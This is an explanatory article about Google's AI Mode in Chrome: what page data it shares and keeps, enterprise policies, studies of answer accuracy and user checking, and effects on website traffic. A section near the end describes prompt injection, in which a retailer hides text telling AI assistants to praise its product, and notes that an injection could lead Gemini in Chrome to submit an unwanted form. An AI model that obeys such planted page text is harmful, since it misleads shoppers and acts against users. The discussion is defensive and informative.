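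In ordinary Chrome, AI Mode gets a page only after the user takes some action, though the user may not think of it as sharing. The clearest example is adding a tab from the plus menu. The address bar also has a button for asking about the current page, and Google says the answer opens in the side panel.

When someone opens a page from a link in the chat, Chrome only suggests the page as context, so just reading it shouldn't send its content to AI Mode. But if they type a follow-up question while the page's label is in the prompt box, Chrome will probably send the page too, even if the question is about something else.

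Pages can also stay available to AI Mode after the question they were shared for. In *Chrome AI Mode can now use open tabs for answers and suggestions*, Venkat describes trying a test version that added each page he asked about to a list. The label changed from "Shared 1 tab" to "Shared 2 tabs" as the list grew, and the tabs stayed available for the session. With this design, a medical page someone asked about in the morning might still be context when they ask about coffee makers later in the same session.

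### What Google promises about page data

According to Google's help page on asking about tabs, screenshots, Lens selections and PDF captures stay available during the session but won't be saved. Google does save the titles and addresses of tabs that the user adds to a thread, so that the user can return to the conversation days or weeks later. It keeps these for "a specific number of months" but doesn't give the number.

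Google also promises not to use raw data from the pages for human review, personalization, ad targeting or training AI models. The promise covers private addresses as well as public ones, so pages behind a login should get the same protection.

These are fairly strong commitments, but the wording leaves some gaps. Google doesn't define a session, which could end when the user closes the panel or the browser, or after a period of inactivity. The examples of temporary data don't include the structured description of a web page, although Google probably means to cover it. Outsiders also can't inspect Google's servers to check that it deletes the captures.

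The titles and addresses can reveal a lot on their own. Google may keep a title such as "Your fertility clinic appointment" long after the screenshot is deleted.

### What the promises leave out

The help page's promises concern web pages, but most of what Google keeps is the user's conversation about those pages. Google's *Find & manage Search Services History* describes the setting that controls this. When it is on, Google saves search queries, AI Mode's answers, and images and files the user uploads. It also saves "info from sites you visit" with Search services, including sites the user browses with AI Mode in Chrome.

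Google is introducing this setting gradually. People who don't have it yet control the same kind of history through an older setting, Web & App Activity.

Google can use the saved history in all four ways that it rules out for raw page data. It can use the history to personalize results and ads, depending on the user's other settings, and to train generative AI models. Human reviewers, including some from outside companies, can also read queries and answers to judge whether a response was inaccurate or harmful. When the shopper in Google's coffee-maker example asks "How easy is this to clean?", the question and the answer, which may well name the machine, can affect the ads they see, though the copy of the retailer's page shouldn't.

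Google disconnects the history from the user's account before training or review, and uses filters to remove identifying and sensitive personal information. Filters for personal information may miss trade secrets, however. Google keeps the training data for up to four years.

Google doesn't clearly define "info from sites" or "raw data", so it is hard to tell how the history fits with the promise about raw data. One possible reading is that the history contains addresses, titles and whatever the answers repeat, but not the captures themselves.

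The rules for a PDF depend on how the user shares it. If the PDF is open in a tab, Chrome makes a capture, which Google treats as temporary. If the user uploads the PDF, it counts as media, a category that includes files and uploaded content, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Google saves media when Search Services History is on and the user has left "Save media" checked. 9to5Google reports that Google uses saved media to improve the models behind AI Mode and other features. Under Google's stated rules, asking about a sensitive PDF in a tab is therefore safer than uploading it.

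| What Google receives | How long Google keeps it | Can Google use it for training or human review? |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, Lens selections and captures of PDFs in tabs | For the session | No |
| Titles and addresses of added tabs | An unstated number of months | Unclear |
| Questions and answers | For a period the user chooses, or indefinitely | Yes, if the history is on |
| Uploaded images and files | As above, if "Save media" is on | Yes, but Google asks permission before outside reviewers see them |

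### The bank balance test

In one of his tests for Dejan, Dan Petrovic opened an online banking portal where he was logged in and asked the assistant for his account balance. It gave the correct figure. Chrome leaves out password fields but doesn't filter the rest of a page by how sensitive it is, so it handles a balance like any other text.

Petrovic wrote that the whole session "remains in user's AI Mode interaction history". This can be consistent with Google's description of temporary data. If the answer was "Your balance is $2,140", that sentence stays in the saved conversation after Google has discarded the capture of the bank's page.

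Petrovic's remark is good evidence only that the conversation remains. To test whether the capture also remains, he could have closed the bank's tab, reopened the thread a few days later, and asked about a transaction that the first answer hadn't mentioned. A correct reply would have suggested that Google still had the page, but he didn't report trying this.

Petrovic calls the assistant Gemini, but his screenshot has a "Shared 1 tab" label like the one Venkat saw in AI Mode, so he may have been using AI Mode's panel. Either way, an assistant that can read a tab can probably read anything the page shows because the user is logged in.

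### Automatic tab sharing

In June 2026, Google was testing a setting in Chrome Canary that would share tabs without the user picking them. Windows Report's *Chrome lets Google AI Mode automatically access open tabs* describes the setting as part of a new "Google Search AI Mode" section of Chrome's settings, under "AI in Chrome". It was off by default. With it on, Chrome would share relevant tabs from the current window, including their content and addresses, in every thread.

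Windows Report doesn't explain how Chrome decides which tabs are relevant. If Chrome chooses them on the user's computer, the other tabs could stay private. If Google's servers choose them, the servers would need at least some information about every tab in the window.

The same settings page had a list called "Never share these sites". A user could add their bank's domain, for example, and AI Mode would not refer to the bank's pages even while they were open. If a thread was already using the site, the change could take up to 30 minutes to take effect. It would therefore be better to fill in the list before turning on automatic sharing, though it only protects sites the user thinks of in advance.

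The feature looked unfinished because the new setting didn't sync with the plus menu's separate "Share open tabs" control for picking tabs by hand.

There is no clear sign that Google has released automatic sharing to ordinary users. Google's help page on tabs describes only adding them by hand. Help pages can be out of date, though, so users can check their settings for a "Google Search AI Mode" section.

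### How users can share less

The most direct way to limit sharing is to remove a tab from the prompt box before sending a question. This works best for tabs that Chrome suggested, because Chrome may already have started uploading a tab that the user picked from the menu.

People who don't want AI Mode in the address bar can right-click the bar and unselect "Always show AI Mode". Google says this hides the AI Mode button and the "Add tabs and more" button. Hiding them makes accidental sharing less likely, but AI Mode still works.

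Chrome's settings don't include a switch to turn off AI Mode, according to Pureinfotech's *How to disable ‘AI Mode’ in address bar and new tab*. An older method that used Chrome's experimental settings no longer works. On Windows, home users can instead edit the Registry, where Windows stores its settings, to apply AIModeSettings, a policy meant for company administrators.

#### Keeping a conversation out of the history

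Temporary threads, a newer option, limit what Google saves. Google's *Temporary threads are now available in AI Mode in Search* (2026) describes them as a way to keep the history clean and avoid personalization. The user starts one by selecting an icon in the upper-right corner of AI Mode. Keverenge's *Google AI Mode gets temporary threads for searches you don't want saved* (2026) reported on 17 November that these threads don't use past preferences or influence later recommendations, and that they were rolling out worldwide on desktop and mobile browsers.

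A temporary thread would have suited Petrovic's bank question because it would have kept the balance out of his history. But Google still receives and processes the question. Keverenge says the conversation disappears from the user's view when they close it, but she doesn't say that Google deletes it at once, or whether the option works in Chrome's side panel.

Incognito windows are another way to keep activity separate. Windows Report's *Chrome AI Mode Is Now Kept Separate From Incognito* describes an update that stops AI-related activity in Incognito from carrying over to the regular browser profile. The separation helps on a shared computer, but it doesn't stop Google from receiving pages. Petrovic wrote in a comment that page reading also worked in Incognito and when he was signed out.

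To stop Google from saving ordinary threads, a user can turn off Search Services History on the My Google Activity page. Unchecking "Save media" is a smaller step, which applies to images, files, audio and video but leaves typed questions in the history. Turning the history off has some limits:

- Google can still use older activity unless the user also deletes it. The "Turn off and delete activity" option does both.
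- Google may temporarily use recent searches to answer new ones, and it still collects some data that isn't connected to the account.
- Google won't use new activity to train its generative AI models unless the user gives feedback. According to Google's help page for AI Mode, feedback includes the latest query and its results. Someone who reports a bad answer about a confidential page may therefore be giving Google that answer to learn from.
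- The user can't pick up earlier conversations where they left off.

#### Deleting a conversation afterwards

A user can delete one search or all of them in AI Mode's history panel. Deleted searches may still appear on the My Activity page, but Google removes them within 24 hours, and the user can delete them there sooner.

A search deleted from AI Mode's history may also remain in the account's Search history. Google's help page for AI Mode in Chrome says this about any deleted search, while its general AI Mode page mentions it only for conversations that began with an AI Overview, which can leave two entries. It makes sense to check Search history however the conversation began.

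Deleting data probably doesn't remove copies that Google has already set aside for training. Google disconnects those copies from the user's account first, so it may be unable to find them when the user deletes the originals.

### What administrators can turn off

Companies and schools can control AI Mode with Chrome's enterprise policies, which are settings that an administrator applies to many browsers at once. Google's release notes for Chrome 147 describe three that matter here:

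| Policy | Value for "off" | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| AIModeSettings | 1 | AI Mode in the address bar and on the New Tab page |
| SearchContentSharingSettings | 1 | Sharing open tabs and Google Drive files with AI Mode, and sharing through Lens |
| GenAiDefaultSettings | 2 | The default for a wide range of AI features, including AI Mode, Lens and Gemini in Chrome |

The number for "off" isn't the same in every row, so entering 1 for all three would not turn off the features that GenAiDefaultSettings covers.

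SearchContentSharingSettings is the most precise choice for a company that accepts AI Mode for general questions but doesn't want it to read internal pages. Google's notes for Chrome 146 list both this policy and GenAiDefaultSettings as ways to turn off tab sharing, but for Google Drive files they mention only SearchContentSharingSettings. Chrome 147 deprecated three older Lens policies in favor of SearchContentSharingSettings. An administrator who has set only GenAiDefaultSettings should probably set this policy too.

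The policies don't remove AI Mode from Google's website. In *Removing completely the Use AI mode from Google search widget*, YakovVoloch (2026) reported that the AI Mode option still appeared in the search bar on google.com after setting AIModeSettings to 1 and GenAiDefaultSettings to 2. A forum reply suggested that the policies were working as intended. Employees could therefore still open AI Mode on the website and paste in text from a document.

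Google says AI Mode has its own terms of service and isn't covered by the data guarantees businesses get for Chrome's built-in AI features, such as the tab organizer. Those features have a setting that lets companies allow them without Google using customer data to improve its models or personalize ads. This setting is the default for company browsers managed through Google's cloud service, but it doesn't apply to AI Mode.

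### An employee with a confidential document

Suppose an employee has a PDF called "Plant closure plan" open in a background Chrome tab and asks AI Mode about train times. Chrome shouldn't send the PDF, because the employee hasn't added it to the thread. If automatic sharing were available and switched on, Chrome could send the PDF if it passed Chrome's relevance check. A question about trains to the town with the plant might be enough.

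The employee then opens the PDF's tab and asks in the side panel, "When do we tell the staff?" Chrome sends the whole file, even though the answer is on one page. AI Mode replies that managers will tell staff on 3 March. Under Google's rules, this leaves the following:

1. The PDF capture lasts for the session. Google doesn't use it for training or human review.
2. If the employee added the tab to the thread, Google keeps its title and address for some months. The title alone gives away that a plant is closing.
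3. If the account's history is on, Google saves the question and the answer, including the date. It can use both for training, and reviewers may read them without seeing whose account they came from.

Google says it doesn't use Search Services History from school and university accounts to train generative AI, but that statement doesn't cover employer accounts. Some employers have turned off Search history for their staff, and only an administrator can turn it back on. Google also warns that when someone is signed in to several accounts in one browser, activity from one may be saved in another's history. The closing date could therefore be saved in the employee's personal account, where the company can't delete it.

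If the employee notices the mistake, they can delete the thread from AI Mode's history and then check Search history and My Activity. This removes the copies they can see but doesn't undo the upload.

The company could have prevented this upload by setting SearchContentSharingSettings to 1. The employee could still have used AI Mode for the train times, but could not have attached the tab. The company would still need a rule against pasting confidential text into AI Mode on google.com, because the policy only controls sharing through Chrome.

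## How reliable are answers about an open page, and do readers check them?

AI Mode answers most simple factual questions correctly but does worse on recent news and on questions that contain a false assumption. The independent tests described below measured answers from web searches, so they are only indirect evidence of how well AI Mode reads an open page. Readers could catch some mistakes by opening the sources, but many don't.

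### Two tasks in one answer

AI Mode can answer a question about an open page using both the page itself, which Chrome sends to the model, and a web search, which also requires the model to find good sources. Readers may therefore be able to confirm only part of an answer from the page on screen.

Google's announcement included the question "How easy is this to clean?" but no answer. The table below breaks down an invented answer about the Brio 2, the made-up coffee maker from the example product page above.

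| Statement in the answer | Could the retailer's page support it? | A better place to check |
|---|---|---|
| The water tank and drip tray are dishwasher-safe. | Yes, if the specifications include it | The manual |
| Rinse the milk nozzle after every latte. | Perhaps, but the cleaning guide is more likely to | The cleaning guide |
| Descale the machine every two months. | Probably not, and the right interval depends on the local water | The manual |
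| Some owners complain that milk dries inside the nozzle. | Only if the page has customer reviews | Review sites |
| It is easier to clean than most machines at this price. | No, because this requires information about other machines | A comparative test |

The second row is easy to get wrong because Chrome's copy of the product page includes the text and address of the link to the cleaning guide, but not the guide itself. AI Mode would have to find the guide separately to use it. Chrome's copy of the page may also lack the reviews in the fourth row.

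AI Mode can report a page accurately and still mislead a shopper, because the page itself may be wrong. For example, a retailer that wants to sell a machine may describe a part as dishwasher-safe when the manual recommends washing it by hand.

A shopper can quickly separate the two tasks by asking AI Mode for the exact words on the page that support a statement, then looking for them with the browser's "find in page" command. If they aren't there, the statement may have come from another website, or the model may have made a mistake. In his test version, Venkat also saw a panel listing the sources for each response. Such a list shows that AI Mode used other websites, but the shopper still has to work out which statement came from which one.

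### How accurate AI Mode is when it searches the web

Some of the newest figures for AI Mode itself come from Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026). Common Sense Media is an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Its researchers tested AI Mode and AI Overviews between 19 May and 1 July 2026, using accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Most of the report concerns risks to children, but one of its tests measured accuracy on current facts and news:

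| Type of question | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts, such as who holds an office or a sports record: correct answers | 90–100% across runs | 85–90% |
| News from the previous few days: fully accurate answers | About 75% | About 75% |
| Questions with a false assumption: answers that rejected it | About 80% | About 50% |

The third type of question is about something that hasn't happened, such as the result of "yesterday's" Senate vote when there was no vote. AI Mode usually pointed out the problem. But when a researcher asked for the final outcome of a US government case against TikTok, both products described the case as over while it was still in court.

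Mistakes about news tended to be in the details. During a disease outbreak, both products named the right disease but gave case and hospitalization numbers that didn't match the official ones. An error like this is hard to notice because the rest of the answer is right.

The test used a total of 280 prompts across both products and both kinds of account, so each percentage is based on a fairly small set of questions. All the accounts were in the San Francisco area. Google has changed the models available in AI Mode since July, and adults may get somewhat different answers from children. The figures are therefore a rough guide to AI Mode in mid-2026.

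Google had a chance to correct factual errors before publication and told the nonprofit it had made changes in response to some of the prompts. Bonggolto (2026) updated *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* to report that Google disputed the nonprofit's claims. The article focuses on child safety, so the dispute may have little to do with the accuracy figures.

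In August 2025, the Washington Post and a group of librarians tested nine AI search tools, and AI Mode gave the most accurate answers, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Most Accurate Free AI Revealed... ChatGPT Ranks Second, Who Is No.1?*. The Saudi newspaper Okaz adds that the test used 30 difficult questions, some about recent events or images, and that three librarians checked the answers. Many of the tools failed to give accurate answers, and the test is now more than a year old.

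AI Mode's answers can also change when the same question is repeated. In a separate test on history, Common Sense Media found that 43% of repeated, identical questions produced answers that differed in important ways, with both products counted together. Asking twice can therefore reveal a problem if the answers disagree, but matching answers could still both be wrong.

### Do the cited pages support the answers?

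Researchers have to measure whether an answer is correct separately from whether the page it cites supports it, because either can be true without the other. The available evidence on AI Mode is mostly about accuracy.

Common Sense Media checked what types of sources AI Mode and AI Overviews cited, using more than 2,100 citations, but didn't measure how often the sources supported the answers. It rated 30% of the citations as high-quality, such as those to government agencies, universities and peer-reviewed research. Another 29% were to sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, where no editor checks what people post. The average response had nearly eight citations, all formatted the same way, so a reader couldn't tell a medical journal from a forum post without looking at the name.

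*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) similarly reports that AI search cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than traditional search, based on 2.8 million search results collected in 2024 and 2025. This finding is about AI search in general.

The AI company Oumi measured how often cited pages support the claims in Google's AI Overviews, rather than in AI Mode. It used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, and compared 4,876 claims from the overviews with the pages they cited, which supported 67% of them. Oumi calls the other claims hallucinations, but "unsupported" is a safer description, because a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't contain it. Most of the unsupported claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly.

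Oumi's figures also make it possible to work out how much a supporting source would tell a reader. Out of every 100 claims:

- 92 were in correct overviews, and the cited pages supported 63 of them.
- 8 were in incorrect overviews, and the cited pages supported 4 of them.

About 94% of supported claims (63 out of 67) were therefore in correct overviews, compared with about 88% of unsupported claims (29 out of 33). Support was only a weak sign that an overview was correct. One reason could be that a source supports a minor detail while the main answer is wrong.

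Oumi found that overviews from Gemini 3 were more accurate than those from Gemini 2, but the cited pages supported fewer of their claims. Gemini 3 may be answering more questions correctly from its training, then citing pages that only partly match the answers.

Google objected to Oumi's methods, according to The Decoder. Oumi used its own AI model to check the answers, and this model can make mistakes too.

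*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested AI Overviews on HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring guides written by physicians. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with citations. The paper suggests that the cited pages may be out of date, that Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages, or that the citations may not reflect what the model used. HealthBench questions are longer than typical Google searches, so the result may not apply to short health questions.

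Opening a source is still useful, because someone who reads a good medical page gets the correct information directly, whatever the overview said. But a link, or even a matching sentence on the linked page, is weak evidence that the whole answer is right.

### Answering from the page itself

When the user supplies the page, AI Mode doesn't have to find the right source, but it still has to read the page correctly, and Google's search AI sometimes fails to do that.

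The Decoder describes two cases from the New York Times, both involving AI Overviews. In one, Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which names the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but answered that there was no record of his induction. The Miami Herald adds that the website listed 165 people. In the other, Google found the right tourism website for Goldsboro, North Carolina, but named the wrong river as the one west of the city.

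If someone opens the Hall of Fame's list next to the chat and asks whether Ma is on it, AI Mode could still miss his name, but the reader can search the list for "Ma" in a few seconds. These two examples don't show how often such errors occur, because journalists choose cases where something went wrong.

Venkat's test gives a better idea of what people ask about open pages. He typed "solve question number 3" on a study page and got a full answer. He also asked for a summary of an article about NPUs (computer chips for AI) and got a structured one. He doesn't say whether either answer was correct.

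The two requests also need different checks. He could have compared the summary with the article, since everything in a good summary should be there. The study page contained the question but not necessarily the solution, so to check the answer he might have had to work through the problem himself or find an answer key.

Researchers can measure this skill by giving a model a document and a question, then comparing every statement in the answer with the document. The test measures whether the model sticks to the text, so it loses points for adding a true fact from elsewhere. The coffee-maker shopper may welcome such additions, so a high score would apply to the first row of the table above but not to the last.

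A score from a test like this would also apply only if the model had received a complete and current document, which isn't guaranteed in Chrome.

### How often do people open the sources?

People rarely click the sources in AI Overviews. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview.

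The true figure may be a little higher, because the researchers recorded at most three sources per overview and looked only at the next page each person visited. They also collected the overviews in April, after the searches, so some sources may have changed. Not clicking isn't always careless, since someone looking up a film's running time may not think the answer is worth checking.

A small study suggests that people often don't check AI Mode's answers even when researching major purchases. Citation Labs' *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026) describes 48 Americans who thought aloud during 185 such research tasks. When they used AI Mode, 74% of their shortlists came directly from its answer, with no check elsewhere. Citation Labs is a marketing company with an interest in the subject, and the participants weren't spending their own money. Still, the study tested AI Mode itself and is the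 closest one here to the coffee-maker example.

#### An experiment with right and wrong answers

These studies can't show whether people check more when an answer is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested this by controlling the answers. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. About half of the answers were wrong, with the wrong ones chosen at random for each person. The answers contained working links, and a "Web Search" button opened Google results in a new tab. A browser extension recorded the pages people opened.

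Most people either checked outside the AI tools for every question or never did. For each of the six questions, 82 people opened at least one outside page, such as a website or a page of search results, while 63 never opened one. People who highly trusted chatbots were much less likely to check, and people were more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Whether the answer was wrong made no measurable difference to how likely they were to check.

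The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the pages people opened outside the AI tools. People who search separately instead of clicking links in AI Mode would rarely see the side-by-side view, because a separate search doesn't open it.

Opening more websites also didn't make people more accurate, probably partly because the researchers chose questions with conflicting or misleading sources. For example, they asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress, but the chatbot's wrong answer was a kind of mosquito, which isn't a single animal. Someone could open a page about deadly animals and become more confident in the wrong answer. People who consulted another AI tool did slightly better, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to do so, and those people may have differed in other ways.

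The chatbot's tone also had an effect. About half of the participants got a friendly version that used emojis and phrases like "Amazing question!" After adjusting for other factors, their odds of accepting its wrong answers were about twice those of the other participants. Common Sense Media found that AI Mode also uses friendly phrases, such as "I'm happy to help", though a milder tone may have a smaller effect.

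The participants were doing a paid task with a search button in front of them, so they probably checked more than they would at home. That may be why 41% of them looked outside the AI tools every time, while people in the browsing study clicked on a source in 1% of visits. The figures also measure different things, since a separate Google search counted as checking in the experiment.

#### Trust doesn't fully explain it

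People may skip the sources even when they don't particularly trust the answers. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Stephanie Wang and colleagues with 1,100 people using Google in their everyday browsing. Those who had to use AI Mode to search clicked through to websites less often and reported less trust and satisfaction. They complained about having fewer sources and difficulty reaching particular websites. Some may have wanted to check more than AI Mode made convenient.

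### Does it help to have the page next to the chat?

Showing the page beside the chat should help readers catch some mistakes. If AI Mode gives the price of a coffee maker as $89 and the page lists it at $109, a shopper can see the difference without changing tabs. The shopper is less likely to notice it on a small screen or when the price is far down the page.

But the open page could make people trust too much of the answer. *The Rise of AI Search* reports an experiment in which references significantly increased people's trust in AI search results. A page open beside the chat may have a similar effect. Someone who sees on the page that the answer gives a product's price correctly might also believe its descaling advice, which came from another website. The experiment didn't test this layout, so the effect could be smaller or absent.

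Google's claim that its early testers stayed focused came without figures, and it doesn't show whether they noticed mistakes in the answers. Someone focused on choosing a coffee maker can still miss a mistake and buy the wrong one.

A simple experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give everyone the same AI answers and randomly choose who sees the source next to the chat and who has it in another tab. Some answers would contain an error that the page contradicts, such as a wrong price, and others an error that only another source could reveal, such as the wrong descaling interval. The results would show whether the side-by-side layout helps readers catch more of the first kind of error but makes them miss more of the second.

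Until there are results like these, the experiment by Yazan and colleagues is a reason to expect a modest benefit from the side-by-side view. Many participants either always checked or never did, and the view mainly makes checking easier for people who already click on links.

### Pages that try to influence the answer

Someone can also mislead an AI assistant on purpose by putting text on a web page that the assistant may treat as an instruction instead of as information. This is called a **prompt injection**. For example, a dishonest retailer might include a message telling AI assistants to praise its coffee maker. The model receives a shopper's question and the page's text together, and it can fail to tell them apart. The shopper may never scroll far enough to see the message.

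False claims on a web page can influence an answer even if the page contains no hidden instructions. Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive, told the Miami Herald that people can get AI Overviews to describe them as experts by publishing a blog post that calls them experts. Google replied that its search AI uses the same ranking and safety protections that keep most spam out of its results, and that most of the examples were unrealistic searches.

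Google's reply was about spam in search results, though it presumably covers AI Mode, which is part of Google Search. Ranking can keep a bad page out of an answer when AI Mode chooses the sources, but not when the user has already opened the page and added it to the question. Google's other safety protections may help then, but Google didn't explain in its reply how they would work on an open tab.

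A successful injection could do more harm in Gemini in Chrome than in AI Mode, because Gemini can also act on websites and could, for example, send a form the user didn't want sent. In AI Mode, as Google announced it in April 2026, the more likely result is a misleading answer. The two products therefore need partly different protections. Asking the user to confirm a purchase would limit what an injection could make Gemini do, but it wouldn't stop AI Mode from recommending the wrong product.

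For a page from an unfamiliar website, it is safer to check important claims against a source that the website doesn't control. If the current thread includes private tabs, it also makes sense to start a new thread before asking about such a page, so that the model doesn't have both as context together.

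## What happens to the visits that websites receive?

A click in AI Mode still gives the website a normal visit, but the page has less room on the screen. In two field experiments, people who used AI Mode visited fewer websites than people who used ordinary Google Search. There appears to be no published study of how the side-by-side view itself affects visits.

### What a website records after a click

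Chrome loads the real page, so the site's ads, cookies and visitor counters work as usual. If the shopper in Google's coffee-maker example opens a retailer's page from the chat, the retailer can count the visit and take an order.

The retailer can't see the conversation, though. When the shopper asks "How easy is this to clean?", Chrome copies the page it has already drawn, which shouldn't require another request to the website. The retailer may notice a difference only in how the shopper uses the page. PPC Land suggests that visits could become shorter if people get answers from the chat instead of scrolling down the page.

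Site owners also want to know where visitors came from. Browsers normally send the website this information, called the referrer. When AI Mode was new, a "noreferrer" instruction in its links made browsers leave the referrer out, so analytics programs counted the visits as "direct", as if people had typed in the address. Google fixed this on 23 May 2025, according to PPC Land. Visits from AI Mode should now look like other visits from Google, so the referrer alone doesn't distinguish them from clicks on ordinary search results.

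The side-by-side view could have complicated this again, because Chrome's 2025 code replaces the original click with a new one, which includes the referrer only if Chrome passes it on. Glenn Gabe tested the view and saw the visits in Google Analytics, but he didn't say which source was listed for them. Site owners can check by clicking a link to their own site in AI Mode and looking up the source of that visit.

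A website can get a hint that the chat is open by comparing the width of the page with the width of the browser window. If the page is much narrower, something else is taking up space, which could be AI Mode, Gemini in Chrome or another side panel.

### What Google's reports tell site owners

Google's free Search Console tool shows site owners how often their pages appear in Google Search and how often people click on them. Its totals have included AI Mode since 17 June 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* reported at the time that owners would not be able to separate AI Mode clicks from the rest.

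Google announced a separate report on AI features a year later, in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). At first it was open to only some websites and showed only impressions, meaning how often links to a site appeared. Google began adding clicks on 1 December 2026, according to Schwartz's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (2026). It also added "query groups", which show the topics people asked about. Google doesn't show individual questions because so many are unique that it considers them a privacy concern.

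The new report still combines AI Mode with AI Overviews. Google's help page *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, which predates the click data, lists page, country, date and device as ways to divide the figures, but not the AI feature that showed the link.

| What a site owner might ask | Can they find out? |
|---|---|
| How many clicks came from Google's AI features? | Yes, in Search Console since December 2026 |
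| Did a click come from AI Mode or from an AI Overview? | No, Google combines them |
| What did the visitor ask? | Only the general topic |
| Was the chat open next to the page? | Not directly, but an unusually narrow page is a hint |
| Did the visitor ask the chat about the page? | No |

In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) points out another problem for news sites. An AI Overview can contain a Top Stories box, the row of headlines that also appears in ordinary search. Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, a news site could have a healthy AI click rate even if few people click on its articles when an answer cites them.

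### How much room the page gets

The chat narrows the viewport, the part of the window where the page is drawn. Many websites change their layout when the viewport falls below a certain width. A common threshold is 1,024 pixels. In a window 1,440 pixels wide, the viewport falls below this threshold if the chat is wider than 416 pixels.

Google didn't give the chat's default width in its announcement, so the table below shows several possibilities. It leaves out scroll bars and borders. The last column covers three common ad widths (970, 728 and 300 pixels).

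| Width of the chat | Width left for the page | Likely layout | Widest ad that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 pixels | 1,080 pixels | Desktop | 970 pixels |
| 416 pixels | 1,024 pixels | Desktop, but only just | 970 pixels |
| 480 pixels | 960 pixels | Tablet | 728 pixels |
| 740 pixels | 700 pixels | Tablet | 300 pixels |

In a tablet layout, the menu often shrinks to a single button, so visitors need an extra click to see the site's other sections. A column on the right may move below the article, along with any ads in it. Visitors who don't scroll that far won't see those ads, even though the site records a normal visit.

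The last row matches the page width of about 700 pixels assumed in *Chrome AI Mode Side-by-Side*, a guide by the marketing agency Digital Applied. The guide warns that a cookie banner could grow from 20% of the screen to 50%. This seems a little high, because a banner's text needs about twice as many lines at 700 pixels as at 1,440. That would bring the banner to around 40%, although stacked buttons could add more.

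Harley Helmer, who leads a search marketing team at the agency Americaneagle.com, asked on LinkedIn how anyone was supposed to design a website for "THAT screen size". Most modern sites can already adapt to a tablet-sized screen, so they shouldn't break. But tablet layouts tend to have large buttons and show less on each screen, which is a poor fit for someone with a mouse and a desktop monitor. People with large windows may notice no change in layout, because in a window 1,920 pixels wide, the chat would have to be wider than 896 pixels to push the page below the 1,024-pixel threshold.

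### More clicks or less attention?

Search marketers disagreed about what the side-by-side view would do. Liam Hauck, who works on search for travel brands, expected more people to click because they no longer have to "leave" their search to look at a website. Gabe was more concerned about how people's behavior would change now that a page has to share the window with AI Mode. Joshua Squires of the marketing agency Amsive gave a one-word reaction, "miserable".

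Hauck and Gabe could both be right, because people might click more often but pay less attention to each page. Whether a website gains depends on which effect is larger and on how the site makes money.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a news site gets 1,000 visits from AI Mode and each visitor opens 2.0 pages on average, for 2,000 page views. After the change, visitors ask the chat some of their follow-up questions and open only 1.6 pages on average. The site now needs 1,250 visits to reach 2,000 page views, 25% more than before.

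If the narrower layout also reduces the ads people see per page from four to three, each visit brings 4.8 ad views (1.6 pages with three ads each). The site then needs about 1,667 visits, or 67% more, to get the 8,000 ad views it used to get from 1,000 visits.

A shop, by contrast, loses nothing from unopened pages if the coffee-maker shopper orders a machine after looking at just one. Its main risk is that the chat recommends a competitor's machine while the shopper is still deciding. Hauck's optimism may therefore be more justified for his travel clients, who sell trips, than for a newspaper that depends on ads.

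PPC Land wrote in April that neither Google nor independent researchers had collected the data needed to show what happens to website visits, and that still seems to be true. A study could compare American desktop visits with phone visits before and after 16 April 2026, since phones don't have the side-by-side view.

A single website would struggle to find an effect this way, because AI Mode probably brings only a small share of its visits. If that share is 2% and those visitors view 1.6 pages instead of 2.0, the average for all visitors falls only from 2.000 to 1.992, which would be too small to distinguish from normal daily variation. Google could measure the effect much better by randomly turning the side-by-side view off for some AI Mode users.

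### How often people click through from AI Mode

The best evidence on AI Mode as a whole is the randomized trial by Wang and colleagues. According to Lazuk, having to use AI Mode reduced the share of searches that led to outside websites by 18.8 percentage points. For people whose Google had no AI features, that share rose by 8.8 points. AI Mode reduced clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia.

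The AI Mode period in *Studie* (Dobler, 2026) lasted one week, which may be too short for people to get used to a new way of searching. The participants also couldn't choose when to use AI Mode. Someone who wants to open their bank's website would normally use ordinary search, so websites probably lose fewer clicks when people choose AI Mode themselves. Use of competing search engines also rose by 11.2 points, so some of the lost visits may have reached websites through those instead.

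Agarwal and Sen report a similar result from a second experiment in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*. People who used AI Mode visited substantially fewer websites than people who searched the traditional way, but the researchers call this result preliminary. PPC Land adds that people who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to drop out, so those who stayed may not be typical.

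Neither experiment shows what the side-by-side view does, because both compared AI Mode as a whole with other versions of Google Search.

#### The first click figures from Search Console

The newest figures, from December 2026, look much lower, partly because they measure something different. Wang and colleagues counted the share of searches that led to a website. Search Console divides a site's clicks by its impressions. If an answer shows links to eight websites and the user opens one, Wang and colleagues would count one successful search out of one. In Search Console, the eight sites together would have one click from eight impressions, or 12.5%.

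In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, Schwartz (2026), who edits Search Engine Roundtable, reports figures he collected from about ten websites. The sites received around 250,000 clicks from 165 million impressions, a rate of 0.15%. Rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%.

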